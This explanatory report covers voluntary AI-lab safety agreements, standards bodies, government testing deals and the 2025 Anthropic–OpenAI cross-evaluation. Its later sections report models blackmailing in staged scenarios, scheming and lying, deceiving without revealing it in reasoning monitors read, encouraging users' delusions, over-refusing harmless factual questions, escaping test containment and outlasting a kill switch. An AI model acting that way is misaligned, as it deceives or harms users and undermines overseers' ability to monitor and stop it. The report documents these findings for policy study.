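# Voluntary agreements among AI labs on safety standards, joint research, information sharing and compute accounting

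## What are these agreements, and why would rival labs make them?

A voluntary agreement among AI labs is a promise that competing companies make to one another, without being legally required to, about how they will build, test or release their most capable models. Labs here are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, that develop frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. The promise may be a public pledge, a condition of membership in a joint body, or a signed contract, and the companies that join are called signatories.

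By December 2026 the labs had put some of these ideas into practice and only talked about others. Six large US companies had signed an agreement to warn each other about certain dangers. OpenAI and Anthropic had carried out a joint safety evaluation of their released models. Those two and Google were working on a common standards body, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (The Straits Times, 2026). The labs had only talked about slowing down together. The four biggest endorsed a slower pace within nine hours one Saturday in September (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*), but their endorsements didn't commit them to a particular speed.

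A few technical terms come up in nearly every proposal. To train a model, a lab adjusts an enormous collection of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a July 2024 memorandum from the think tank Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), describes weights as purely functional, meaning that a computer can follow them but a human cannot read them. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model. A lab can keep the weights on its own servers and sell access to the model, or it can publish them, making the model open-weight. Anyone can then run or modify it, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

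Training also takes a great deal of arithmetic, which is counted in floating-point operations. One such operation, or FLOP, is a single calculation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers with decimal points. Training compute is the total number of these operations used to train a model. (Engineers also write FLOPS for operations per second, which measures how fast a chip works.) Training compute is useful for setting rules because it is a number that rivals can compare, at least roughly, without showing each other how their models work.

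### How they differ from policies, pledges and testing deals

A safety promise is an agreement between labs only if each has some claim to be consulted before the other changes it. Labs make many promises that don't meet this condition, the most familiar being the safety framework, a policy a lab publishes that links dangerous capabilities to the safeguards they require. Two labs may publish similar frameworks, and may even have compared drafts, but each can rewrite its own without asking the other.

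Pledges to governments are harder to tell apart from agreements between labs, because rivals often sign the same text on the same day. The White House commitments of 2023 took this form, as did two pledges in 2026. Six technology companies signed the White House Accord in September 2026 and later settled its timetable for auditors and internal controls with administration officials, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Ten companies and six countries signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security in November 2026, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*. The companies promised shutdown mechanisms and outside testing but accepted no shared limits on risk. In each case a government convened the companies and received the promise. The distinction is not sharp, though, because a lab that signs beside its rivals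 probably does so partly because they are signing too.

Testing deals between a lab and a government are a separate kind of agreement. In the United States, labs make them with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office within the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology that began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute. CAISI announced its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google Microsoft and xAI*. On 5 May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. A spokesperson said in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* that the OpenAI and Anthropic partnerships continue under updated memoranda of understanding.

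Under these agreements, government evaluators can examine a model before its public release and keep studying it afterwards. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* adds that developers often provide versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that evaluators can find out what the model can do without those limits. Staff from other agencies may take part, and some testing can take place in classified settings. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased.

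The government's access is real but depends on the companies' goodwill. They may withdraw at any time, no statute requires them to submit a model, and CAISI cannot delay or block a release, according to The Next Web's *Five AI labs now let the US government test their models*. CAISI had fewer than 200 staff. Each deal is also between one company and the government. Nothing in NIST's announcement entitles Google DeepMind to learn what the evaluators found in an OpenAI model, and such findings are a large part of what labs would want from an agreement with each other.

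### Why rivals would agree

Two scaffolding firms in the same town could each have an engineer check every scaffold before handing it over, which would take half a day per job. Builders can't tell a checked scaffold from an unchecked one, so they hire whoever is quicker. Both owners would prefer both firms to check, because then neither would lose customers over the delay and no collapse would scare builders away. But skipping the check looks better to each owner whatever the other does. If the rival checks, skipping wins extra jobs. If the rival skips, checking loses jobs, and a collapse on the rival's site would still hurt everyone in the trade. So neither firm checks. They can avoid this by agreeing that both will check, provided each can see whether the other is keeping the agreement.

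People inside the labs describe their position in much the same way. In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, Felstead (2026) cites a safety researcher who resigned from OpenAI in 2024 and warned that even a well-intentioned lab faces others who can cut corners to catch up, which pushes everybody to go faster. In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), saying that each company is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI research. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for a deliberate, industry-wide pace. One signatory, John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines, added that he would like labs to start designing these tools voluntarily before the government gets involved.

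The labs' problem is worse than the scaffolders' in at least one respect. The first company to build a transformative technology might take most of the market, and LawAI's memorandum gives this winner-take-all structure as the reason firms may disregard safety in a race. A careful scaffolder loses some jobs this month, while a careful lab may fear losing the whole race to a competitor it considers less careful. But labs also have selfish reasons for caution, because customers want products that work as expected and a serious accident would be expensive for the company that caused it. So the example shows why labs might take less care than they would all prefer, but it doesn't show that they take none.

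Labs may also have less public-spirited reasons to cooperate. The Next Web interprets the testing deals with CAISI as partly an attempt to head off legislation by showing that the industry already cooperates. Some also suspect that big companies like rules that small ones can't afford to follow. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei suggested mandatory risk assessments, independent audits and a waiting period before a new model may help develop the next one. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture" and said large labs can absorb its fixed costs, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026). Sacks was criticizing proposed legislation, but his complaint applies at least as well to standards that three large labs write for themselves.

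Amodei's essay, though, makes it hard to explain everything the labs do as an attempt to avoid regulation. He wanted the government to have the power to block training runs and releases, and he argued that only law can ensure every company complies. If he is right, voluntary agreements are at best a stopgap, and even their advocates mostly claim no more than that.

### What labs could agree on

The idea is older than the present race. In its charter, from 2018, OpenAI promised that if another developer with a serious concern for safety was about to reach artificial general intelligence first, it would give up the race and help that developer instead. LawAI counts this promise among the voluntary agreements that have been proposed. Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield gave an early academic statement of the case for cooperation in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*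 (2019). Proposals since then fall into five broad kinds:

- Shared standards: labs adopt the same rules for testing, securing and releasing models.
- Joint research and cross-testing: labs study safety problems together, or one lab runs safety tests on another's model.
- Information sharing: labs tell each other about threats, weaknesses and incidents.
- Compute accounting: labs settle which computation counts, how to measure it and to whom they report it.
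- Coordinated pause: several labs stop or slow defined work when a stated condition is met.

These agreements differ widely in how much a lab must give up. A lab loses little by warning others about a new way to get around a model's safeguards, and it will want to receive the next warning. A lab that pauses loses time, which is what the labs are competing for. Felstead also lists the pooling of compute, where labs share machines so that safety testing has enough computing power. Pooling is closer to joint research and has little to do with compute accounting.

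Whether these agreements are enough depends on what they are compared with. LawAI's memorandum on how the US government could oversee frontier AI under existing law offers a demanding comparison. It first describes full oversight, in which the government would track and license both the hardware for making frontier models and the creation of the models, and would license their dissemination.

Hardware tracking means knowing who holds the advanced chips and where they are. Creation tracking means knowing who is training a frontier model, at what scale and with what safeguards. Control of spread, which LawAI calls control of proliferation, means limiting who can obtain a finished model, whether by release, sale, copying or theft. Suppose a company buys ten thousand chips, trains a model on them and then publishes the weights. Hardware tracking would detect the purchase, and creation tracking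 would detect the training run. Control of spread would have to happen before publication, because anyone can copy the weights once they are public. LawAI regards agreements among labs as an imperfect and temporary substitute for a regime that does all three.

### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum (FMF), an industry-supported non-profit, is the closest thing these agreements have to a permanent organization. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, a week after they and three other companies met President Biden about voluntary safeguards (AIwire, *Frontier Model Forum*). Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Those six were still the only members in June 2026, when the Forum's executive director listed them for a congressional subcommittee (Meserole (2026), in *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). xAI, the French lab Mistral and Chinese developers are not members.

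Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* lists three tasks for the organisation, which are to identify best practices and support standards, to advance the science of frontier safety and security, and to help industry, government, academia and civil society share information about both. The Forum focuses mainly on large-scale dangers such as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and advanced cyberattacks. It does not lobby. According to Meserole, it has allocated more than $10 million to research and evaluations, and all six members have joined its information-sharing agreement, which covers vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities specific to frontier AI.

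Membership in the Frontier Model Forum is for companies that build or deploy frontier models at scale, so the definition of a frontier model affects who can join. The founders' original announcement, which survives in a copy on Longterm Wiki, reserved the term for models that exceeded the most advanced ones at the time. The Forum now counts any model that outperforms every model that has been in wide deployment for at least twelve months. It loosened the test to bring in more companies, and a lab somewhat behind the leader can now qualify. The Forum's *Membership* also requires applicants to publicly acknowledge the risks of frontier models, disclose guidelines for handling them, have review processes that can delay or suspend a deployment, and commit to taking part and paying for at least three years.

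Those conditions apply when a company joins, and it is less clear what happens if a member later stops meeting them. The Forum's published account of itself mentions no power to inspect or penalise members, whose representatives make up its operating board and whose fees pay for its work. It isn't a regulator, though it is useful when rivals want to cooperate.

No single arrangement includes all the important companies. xAI has a testing deal with CAISI but is not a member of the Forum. Meta and Amazon are Forum members but were not among the five companies with testing deals in May 2026. Google did not join the Paris Call, and Microsoft is not part of the White House Accord. Of the Forum's six members, only OpenAI and Anthropic have joined all four arrangements.

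### From July 2023 to December 2026

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Seven companies meet President Biden about voluntary safeguards, and four of them form the Frontier Model Forum | AIwire |
| 20 May 2024 | The Forum announces that Amazon and Meta have joined | Frontier Model Forum |
| August 2024 | CAISI, then the AI Safety Institute, announces testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic | MeriTalk |
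| 28 March 2025 | The Forum announces its members' information-sharing agreement | Frontier Model Forum |
| 2025 | OpenAI and Anthropic carry out a joint evaluation of released models | Felstead |
| 5 May 2026 | CAISI announces testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI | NIST |
| July 2026 | More than a thousand lab employees call for tools to pace frontier AI | *Pacing the Frontier* |
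| 12 September 2026 | The four biggest labs endorse a slower pace | Berkowitz |
| 15 September 2026 | OpenAI confirms that it is working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body | The Straits Times |
| 29 September 2026 | Six technology companies sign the White House Accord | Ya Libnan |
| 9 November 2026 | Ten companies and six countries sign the Paris Call | Stanciuc |
| 30 November 2026 | Amodei calls for binding law, and OpenAI's leaders argue for shared limits on how capable AI may become | Ya Libnan |
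| 3 December 2026 | Signatories of the White House Accord and US officials set dates for auditors and internal controls | Reuters |

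## What would shared safety standards bind labs to do?

A shared safety standard would oblige labs to test for the same danger in the same way, and to respond in the same way when they find it. Currently, each lab sets its tests and responses in its own safety framework. So even if two labs truthfully report that their new models passed their tests for biological risk, a reader can't tell which model is safer, or whether either is safe.

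### One result, three verdicts

An invented case shows where the comparison fails. Three labs worry that a chatbot could help someone with little training make a biological weapon. They can't test this directly, so as a stand-in they ask a hundred volunteers with a basic knowledge of biology to each plan a difficult but harmless laboratory procedure. Fifty volunteers have only a search engine, and ten of them (20 percent) produce a workable plan. The other fifty also have the chatbot, and fifteen of them (30 percent) succeed.

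The three labs reach different conclusions from the same numbers, without any mistakes in arithmetic, because their rules differ. Lab A calls a model dangerous if it raises the success rate by at least ten percentage points, so it calls this one dangerous. Lab B requires the rate to at least double, and it rose by only half, so Lab B calls the model safe. Lab C requires a difference too large to attribute to luck. With fifty people in each group, a gap of five successes could easily be luck, so Lab C concludes that it has no evidence of danger.

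Real labs wouldn't even start from the same test results. A lab that tests a version that refuses dangerous questions will probably record less danger than a lab that first removes the refusals from an equally capable model. A lab that tests halfway through training may miss abilities that the model picks up later. Labs that agree a model is dangerous may also respond differently. One might filter out risky questions, while another also tightens security around the weights. A filter on the lab's own servers doesn't restrict a thief who runs a stolen copy elsewhere.

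A common standard would therefore have to settle at least five things:

- The threshold: how much extra help counts as dangerous, and help to whom. A model might be a great help to a novice and no help to a trained team.
- The test: which tasks evaluators set, on which version of the model, and at what point before release.
- The evidence: how sure evaluators must be, and what happens when a result is unclear. Lab C took an unclear result as permission to go ahead, but a more cautious rule would require safeguards until a larger trial settled the matter.
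- The safeguard: what a lab must do when a model crosses the threshold, and whether it must do so before more training, before its own staff use the model, or only before release.
- The auditor: who checks all this, who chooses and pays them, and what they may see.

Agreeing on only some of these terms doesn't help much. Labs that share a threshold but not a test can each pick a test their own model is likely to pass. If they agree on everything except the auditor, outsiders have to trust each lab's own report of its results.

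However, if all three labs adopt the same bad test, it will mislead all of them, whereas three different tests might catch problems that one would miss. A sensible standard would probably set a minimum and leave labs free to do more.

### The planned standards authority

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a new American organisation to test the strongest AI models before developers release them. He based the idea on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves. The Straits Times reported that he wanted industry to provide most of the money, so that the organisation could hire first-rate technical staff and pay for the computing power that large-scale tests need. OpenAI said in September that its work with Anthropic and Google grew out of this proposal.

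According to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*, the three companies began discussing the body before Amodei's essay of 12 September, which called on labs to coordinate on testing and auditing. Later that month The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) described a plan to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight. Its provisional name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). Most of what outsiders know about SAFA comes from that story, which cited unnamed people familiar with the plan.

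*报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), a Chinese-language summary of the story, lists four functions for SAFA. SAFA would support third-party testing before a lab deploys a model, write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents, specify how labs should carry out their existing voluntary safety commitments, and set up a system for qualifying independent auditors.

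The work on earlier promises could be the most useful of the four. Labs have often promised things like testing before release, but a lab can keep such a promise with a month of outside testing or an afternoon of its own. A body that set the minimum would hold every lab that made the promise to the same standard.

SAFA would also write the benchmarks used to determine which models need evaluation. The threshold in the invented case was instead used to determine whether a result was dangerous. 李 mentions no result that would oblige a lab to hold a model back. Without such a requirement, SAFA could make labs' results comparable and still leave each lab to decide what to do about them.

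The working group hadn't decided whether SAFA should run tests itself, or how it would divide the work with CAISI, the government's testing office. Some members doubted that CAISI had the resources for increasingly complex evaluations and wanted SAFA to add to CAISI's testing. If SAFA ran the tests, the same people could examine every model in the same way, which would make the results much easier to compare. But the labs would be paying for the body that evaluates their models. Leaving the tests to qualified auditors doesn't remove this problem if each lab can choose its own auditor.

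The names under discussion raise a similar question, because it may be hard to find people who know the field well and have no tie to a lab they would help to judge. Paul Christiano, whom the group considered as a scientific adviser, advises CAISI and also sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Other possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who runs the research non-profit METR. For chief executive, chair and other posts, the group considered people including Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration; Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden; and the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice. The group hadn't yet approached some of them.

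SAFA's independence from government was the labs' second choice. They first wanted a body with federal oversight, but a draft executive order didn't win enough support inside the Trump administration (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). 李 adds that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang had publicly opposed the idea. The White House then told the three labs to agree on standards among themselves before the government became more involved. The plan is therefore partly a substitute for a regulator, though it may also be a first step towards one.

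Nobody has said publicly what would happen to a lab that broke SAFA's rules, and Stan notes that the reports leave SAFA's enforcement powers open. It might be able to expel a member, publish a failed test or do nothing. Its membership is also undecided. By early December 2026 neither the three companies nor a major news outlet had confirmed a launch, so SAFA is best regarded as a plan.

### The White House Accord

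The White House Accord covers less ground than SAFA would, but companies have signed it and it has deadlines. The signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX. On 3 December 2026 they met members of the Trump administration's AI task force, and the White House announced dates for the first steps, which CNA (2026) reported:

- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models. By the same day it is to announce how it will introduce internal controls.
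- By 31 January 2027, each company is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. It will also "aim to" have an independent committee of its board meet to review compliance.

The controls are meant to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI have all signed the Accord. In September, all four confirmed that models had broken out of the closed environments where the companies were testing them, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), a law firm's monthly survey.

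The weak point of the announced terms is the word "internal", which means that each company writes its own minimum standards and hires its own auditor. Suppose the three invented labs joined on these terms and applied them to biological risk. Each auditor would confirm that its lab had followed its own rule, and the three verdicts would differ as much as before. A smaller oddity is that the auditors are due a month before the standards, so an auditor hired on time may have little to audit against at first, though it could perhaps help the company write the standards.

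Even so, an auditor can find out that a lab has broken its own rule, which outsiders usually can't, and a board committee can make sure that directors hear about it. If the auditors were also free to publish their findings, outsiders could compare the six sets of standards, and the lab with the laxest set would be embarrassed. The White House's announcement, as CNA reported it, contains no promise of publication.

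The administration seems to want to reassure the public without new legislation. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, is vice chair of the Super Intelligence Task Force, which President Trump set up to establish AI policy. In November he said the task force would soon publish a list of the laws that already apply to AI labs. He wanted a framework that gave Americans confidence in the companies, because otherwise "535 legislators" might write a regulation that "could kill the industry", according to The Straits Times' *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws*. On this view, the companies' own controls don't have to be comparable, as long as they are credible enough that Congress doesn't legislate.

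### The Paris call

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which companies and governments signed on 9 November 2026, comes closest to a written promise of a common standard. In the text, published as Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), policymakers, researchers and developers commit to establishing a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. The framework is to include common technical standards and test methods, and to cover both loss of human control over a model and misuse, especially for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The declaration leaves the standards to be written later and sets no date for finishing them.

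Under its most concrete provision, the signatories agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standardised format, so that readers can compare them, and to create a shared public repository. If labs kept this promise, readers could at least see that Lab A and Lab B had drawn opposite conclusions from similar evidence. How much they could see would depend heavily on how labs interpreted "non-sensitive", since a lab would have good reason to withhold the details of a test for biological weapons.

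Developers, for their part, promise to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They also promise to support evaluation by qualified outsiders where this is appropriate and proportionate to the risk, and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". Given these qualifications, a lab that now gives outside evaluators a few days with a finished model could argue that it already complies.

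The promise about shutdown is firmer. Developers commit to mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, including during training and internal use. The commitment therefore applies earlier than a pre-release test, and recent events suggest that it should. Fladgate describes an incident on 20 September in which an automated kill switch failed and a model ran for more than two hours until engineers stopped it by hand. Even that switch would have counted as the kind of mechanism developers promise. A real standard would specify how quickly the switch must work and how often it must be tested.

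In the declaration's strongest language, the signatories promise "strict compliance" with safety standards that competent national authorities have established or recognised, under the oversight of those authorities and with independent evaluation by third parties. A lab that ignored such a standard would clearly be breaking its word, but the promise requires nothing where no authority has set or recognised a standard. The declaration also doesn't specify which country's authority counts when a company trains a model in one country and sells access to it in many others.

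Even the published texts differ slightly. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch version both list verification among the areas that urgently need results, but the version in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists only transparency, incident reporting and risk management. Rivals considering an agreement would probably miss verification more than anything else on the list, because it means checking that others are doing what they promised.

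The lists of signatories don't match either. The Canadian list has six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies (Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia). The Dutch list, dated a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom and leaves out Sakana AI. All three added governments took part in the meeting, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), so the Dutch list may include participants that didn't sign. They may instead have signed late, since the call stayed open to new endorsements, but that wouldn't explain why Sakana AI is missing.

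Stanciuc reported that the United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign, although the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting. Amazon and xAI are on neither list of signatories. According to ABC Color, the French presidency presented the call as the first declaration to bring together companies' commitments to a coordinated international response. That description is generous, since the text itself cites the commitments that companies made at the Seoul summit in 2024.

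CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the call lacks enforcement power. BetaKit, a Canadian technology news site, found it unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments, or how effective they could be without the two countries leading in AI. A lab that breaks its Paris commitments currently risks embarrassment and perhaps questions from the governments that also signed.

### Who writes the rules?

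In September, Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. That complaint would become more serious if these arrangements did acquire some force. Gomez didn't deny that AI needs guardrails but, according to The Straits Times, said the dispute was over who writes them, who gets to take part and whose interests they protect.

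Shared standards can burden small labs more than large ones because of the fixed costs Sacks complained about. Suppose a standard requires outside testing, an audit and a security team, which together cost $20 million a year regardless of company size. That is 0.1% of revenue for a lab with revenue of $20 billion, but 20% for one with revenue of $100 million. This can happen without anyone at the large lab intending to harm the small one. People who write a standard tend to describe what their own company already does, so complying adds little to that company's costs. Fladgate reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, similarly warned that labs asking for antitrust exemptions while lobbying for new regulation could look like "moat digging".

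Developers of open-weight models face another obstacle besides cost. Once the weights are public, the developer can't monitor or switch off other people's copies, or stop anyone from editing out the model's refusals, a technique called abliteration. If three labs that mostly sell access to closed models set a standard requiring monitoring and shutdown for every frontier model, it would come close to banning open weights, even without mentioning them. The Paris signatories seem to have anticipated this. They promise shutdown only for operations within a developer's control, and they acknowledge the risk from abliteration while insisting on preserving the benefits of open-weight development.

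The SAFA plan partly addresses cost. According to 李, the working group didn't expect to include Meta or many open-source developers in the first round of evaluations, though SAFA's standards might apply to them later if their models became capable enough. The largest labs would therefore bear the cost first, and a small company whose models stayed below the capability threshold would pay nothing. Hassabis's proposal that industry provide most of the funding would have a similar effect if the largest companies paid the largest share.

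The threshold addresses the cost better than it addresses Gomez's complaint about who takes part. A developer below the threshold is exempt from the rules but may also have no say in them, and they would start to apply just as it began to compete seriously with the companies that wrote them. 李 reports that some people in the industry have raised this worry about SAFA, particularly on behalf of open-source developers.

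The signatures in Paris suggest that the complaint is sincere. Cohere, Mistral and Hugging Face all signed the call, even though signing meant promising common technical standards, outside evaluation and compliance with national rules. Governments and smaller companies had a place in that process, which they don't yet have in SAFA. But the Paris promises have required very little of the signatories so far, so Cohere's signature is only weak evidence of what it would accept from a standard with penalties.

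Zuckerberg instead argued that labs already have strong natural incentives to move at a safe pace without coordination, according to Fladgate. If he is right, a common standard is unnecessary whoever writes it. Meta's choices fit this view fairly well, since it signed the Accord, under which each company sets its own internal standards, and stayed out of the Paris call. But Meta was also among the companies that confirmed containment failures in September. This suggests that natural incentives haven't been enough, though it doesn't prove that a shared standard would have prevented the failures.

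Other critics think self-regulation would be too weak. Bill Gates said in September that it is not enough for AI, Stan reports. He and Gomez could both be right, because a body might be unwilling to stop a release by one of its founders and still impose paperwork that a small rival can't afford. Much would depend on whether SAFA published its threshold in draft and whether developers below it had a vote before the rules applied to them.

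## What can labs learn by doing safety research together and testing each other's models?

A lab learns the most about a rival's model by testing it, but this requires more concessions from the rival than any other kind of cooperation on safety research. Writing papers together, paying into a common fund and sharing computing power are easier to agree on, but they don't let one lab examine another's models.

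### What each lab hands over

Writing a paper together takes researchers' time and some ideas they were willing to publish anyway. In 2025, researchers from several labs, including OpenAI and Anthropic, published a joint paper about chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering. OpenAI (2025) described the paper as concluding that reading this text is a fragile but effective way to notice a model that may be scheming. Every lab can use that result, which the labs produced without giving rivals access to their models.

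The Frontier Model Forum announced its AI Safety Fund in October 2023, with more than $10 million from its founding companies and several philanthropic donors, to pay independent researchers to develop better tests of frontier models. By June 2026, the Forum had allocated $10 million or more. If that came mainly from this fund, most of the original money is probably committed. Even if the Forum's six members had paid $10 million between them, that would be only about $1.7 million each. A grant doesn't give a researcher special access to models, so without a separate arrangement the researcher can test only what any customer can.

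Felstead's proposal to pool computing power would help safety researchers who have good ideas but can't afford to run large tests. The pool would use machine time that labs could have used for training. It could also reveal more than a fund does, because whoever operates the machines may be able to see who is running which jobs and how big they are. Labs could avoid most of this disclosure by donating the time to outside researchers instead of working on the same machines.

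Labs need access to each other's models to test them. This can be the access any paying customer has, or access to an unreleased model with its safeguards off and its reasoning visible. OpenAI and Anthropic have tested each other's models with access close to what a customer has.

### The 2025 exercise

In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own internal safety tests on each other's public models, and both published their findings on 27 August. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports Anthropic's tests of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each lab also reported results for its own models for comparison.

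Each lab tested models through the other's public API, which lets outside software send requests to a model. Each company relaxed some of the filters that run outside its models, because they would have interfered with the tests, but the models kept any caution they had learned in training. The labs shared their results with each other before publishing to reduce the chance of serious misunderstandings.

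| What the tester measured | OpenAI's models | Anthropic's models | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping a password secret | o3 had a perfect score | Both had perfect scores | OpenAI |
| Declining to answer factual questions | o3 and o4-mini declined far less often | Declined up to 70% of the time | OpenAI |
| Declining questions about music | Nearly always tried to answer | Sonnet 4 declined 81%, Opus 4 62% | OpenAI |
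| Refusing harmless requests in extreme scenarios | o3 in about 4% of conversations | Sonnet 4 in under 1% | Bowman and colleagues |
| Blackmail in a staged scenario | o3 in 9% of runs, o4-mini in 1% | Not comparable, because the scenario differed | Bowman and colleagues |

OpenAI asked the factual questions with web browsing switched off, so the models had to rely on memory. The Claude models made few false statements about real people, largely because they declined to answer. On a second set of short factual questions, o3 and the Claude models had roughly the same ratio of right to wrong answers. For example, if one model declines 70 of 100 questions and gets 15 right and 15 wrong, and another declines 10 and gets 45 right and 45 wrong, their ratios are the same, but the second gives three times as many correct answers and three times as many false ones. Which is safer depends on how much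 harm a false answer does, which the test doesn't measure.

To test resistance to jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into giving forbidden help, OpenAI asked 60 questions, each disguised in about 20 ways. The Claude models were most vulnerable to a very simple disguise, asking how people did something harmful in the past. They scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini overall, but OpenAI's staff read through the failures and concluded that most of this gap came from mistakes by the automatic grader, which often marked tactful refusals as failures. That correction favoured a competitor, which is some reason to trust the report.

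OpenAI also put the models through 13 staged tasks that tempted them to cheat and then lie about it, and ran each task 100 times. In one, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that using it would produce a much better result. o3 and Sonnet 4 schemed least, and the two companies' models barely differed. When o3 planned to lie, its chain of thought usually made this obvious. Opus 4 often deceived without mentioning deception in its reasoning, so a monitor that relied on the reasoning would have had more trouble catching it.

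Anthropic's main tool was an automated tester, a version of Claude that played difficult users in long conversations. The misuse scores came from about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 of 80 turns. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often gave detailed help with clearly harmful requests, including planning terrorist attacks and making drugs, when given standing instructions that encouraged them to cooperate. Opus 4 did many of the same things but resisted more, and Sonnet 4 was about as cautious as o3. In an experiment with a different automated tester, though, o3 did no better than the Claude models.

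The same conversations revealed sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement and praise, in every model, though it was less of a problem in o3. A worse form, in which a model encouraged a user's apparent delusions, appeared at least occasionally in all six and was most common in Opus 4 and GPT-4.1. It usually developed gradually, so a test that asks one question and grades one answer would miss it. The model would first suggest seeking help, the user would ignore this, and after a few turns the model would start to agree with the user.

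### What the second lab added, and what neither could show

The strongest argument for cross-testing is that two labs can get opposite results when they measure what sounds like the same thing. Sonnet 4 almost never refused harmless requests in Anthropic's tests, which used high-stakes scenarios, but it declined most factual questions about music in OpenAI's. Both results can be correct because the tests covered different kinds of requests. A reader who had seen only Anthropic's results would have thought the model more willing to answer than it was.

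OpenAI learned something similar about its own models. It had already reported that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were easier to jailbreak than its reasoning models. Bowman and colleagues added that, when the standing instructions were permissive, a direct request usually worked without any trick. Anthropic also tested for behaviour that OpenAI's report didn't cover, such as leaking evidence of wrongdoing to journalists, which all the models did occasionally.

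The exercise couldn't show which company's models were safer, and both labs warned against using the results that way. Each had designed its tests around its own models. OpenAI had written nearly all of its scheming tasks to catch its smaller reasoning models. Anthropic ran most of its tests in a setup built for Claude, in which GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors with software tools in about 6% of conversations. Anthropic usually used Claude Opus 4, one of the models under test, as the judge. The judge normally wasn't told which model it was grading, but it might still have given higher scores to answers that resembled its own.

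The labs also had different access to each other's models. Anthropic couldn't use tests that depend on a model's private reasoning, while OpenAI published excerpts of Opus 4's reasoning. Some models detected that they were being tested, which may have changed their behavior. The models were already on sale, so the results came too late to affect their release, and OpenAI had launched GPT-5 by the time the reports appeared.

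### The contract of 2026

In September 2026 The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported that the two companies had discussed a more formal arrangement, a contract to test each other's models. *오픈AI-앤트로픽, '서로 AI 모델 검증' 협약 추진*, an account of that story by the Korean broadcaster SBS, says lawyers had worked early in the year to complete a legally binding agreement. A person who knew about the talks said it was unclear whether the companies had concluded it before July 2026, when unreleased OpenAI agents spent four days breaking into the systems of OpenAI and other companies, including the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Both labs declined to comment.

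Other accounts differ on what happened next. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*, described negotiations still going on in late September. Ehsan (2026), in the investment commentary *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, repeated a podcast's claim that the companies had abandoned the deal for unknown reasons. None of these accounts describes a signed contract, so it is safest to assume there isn't one.

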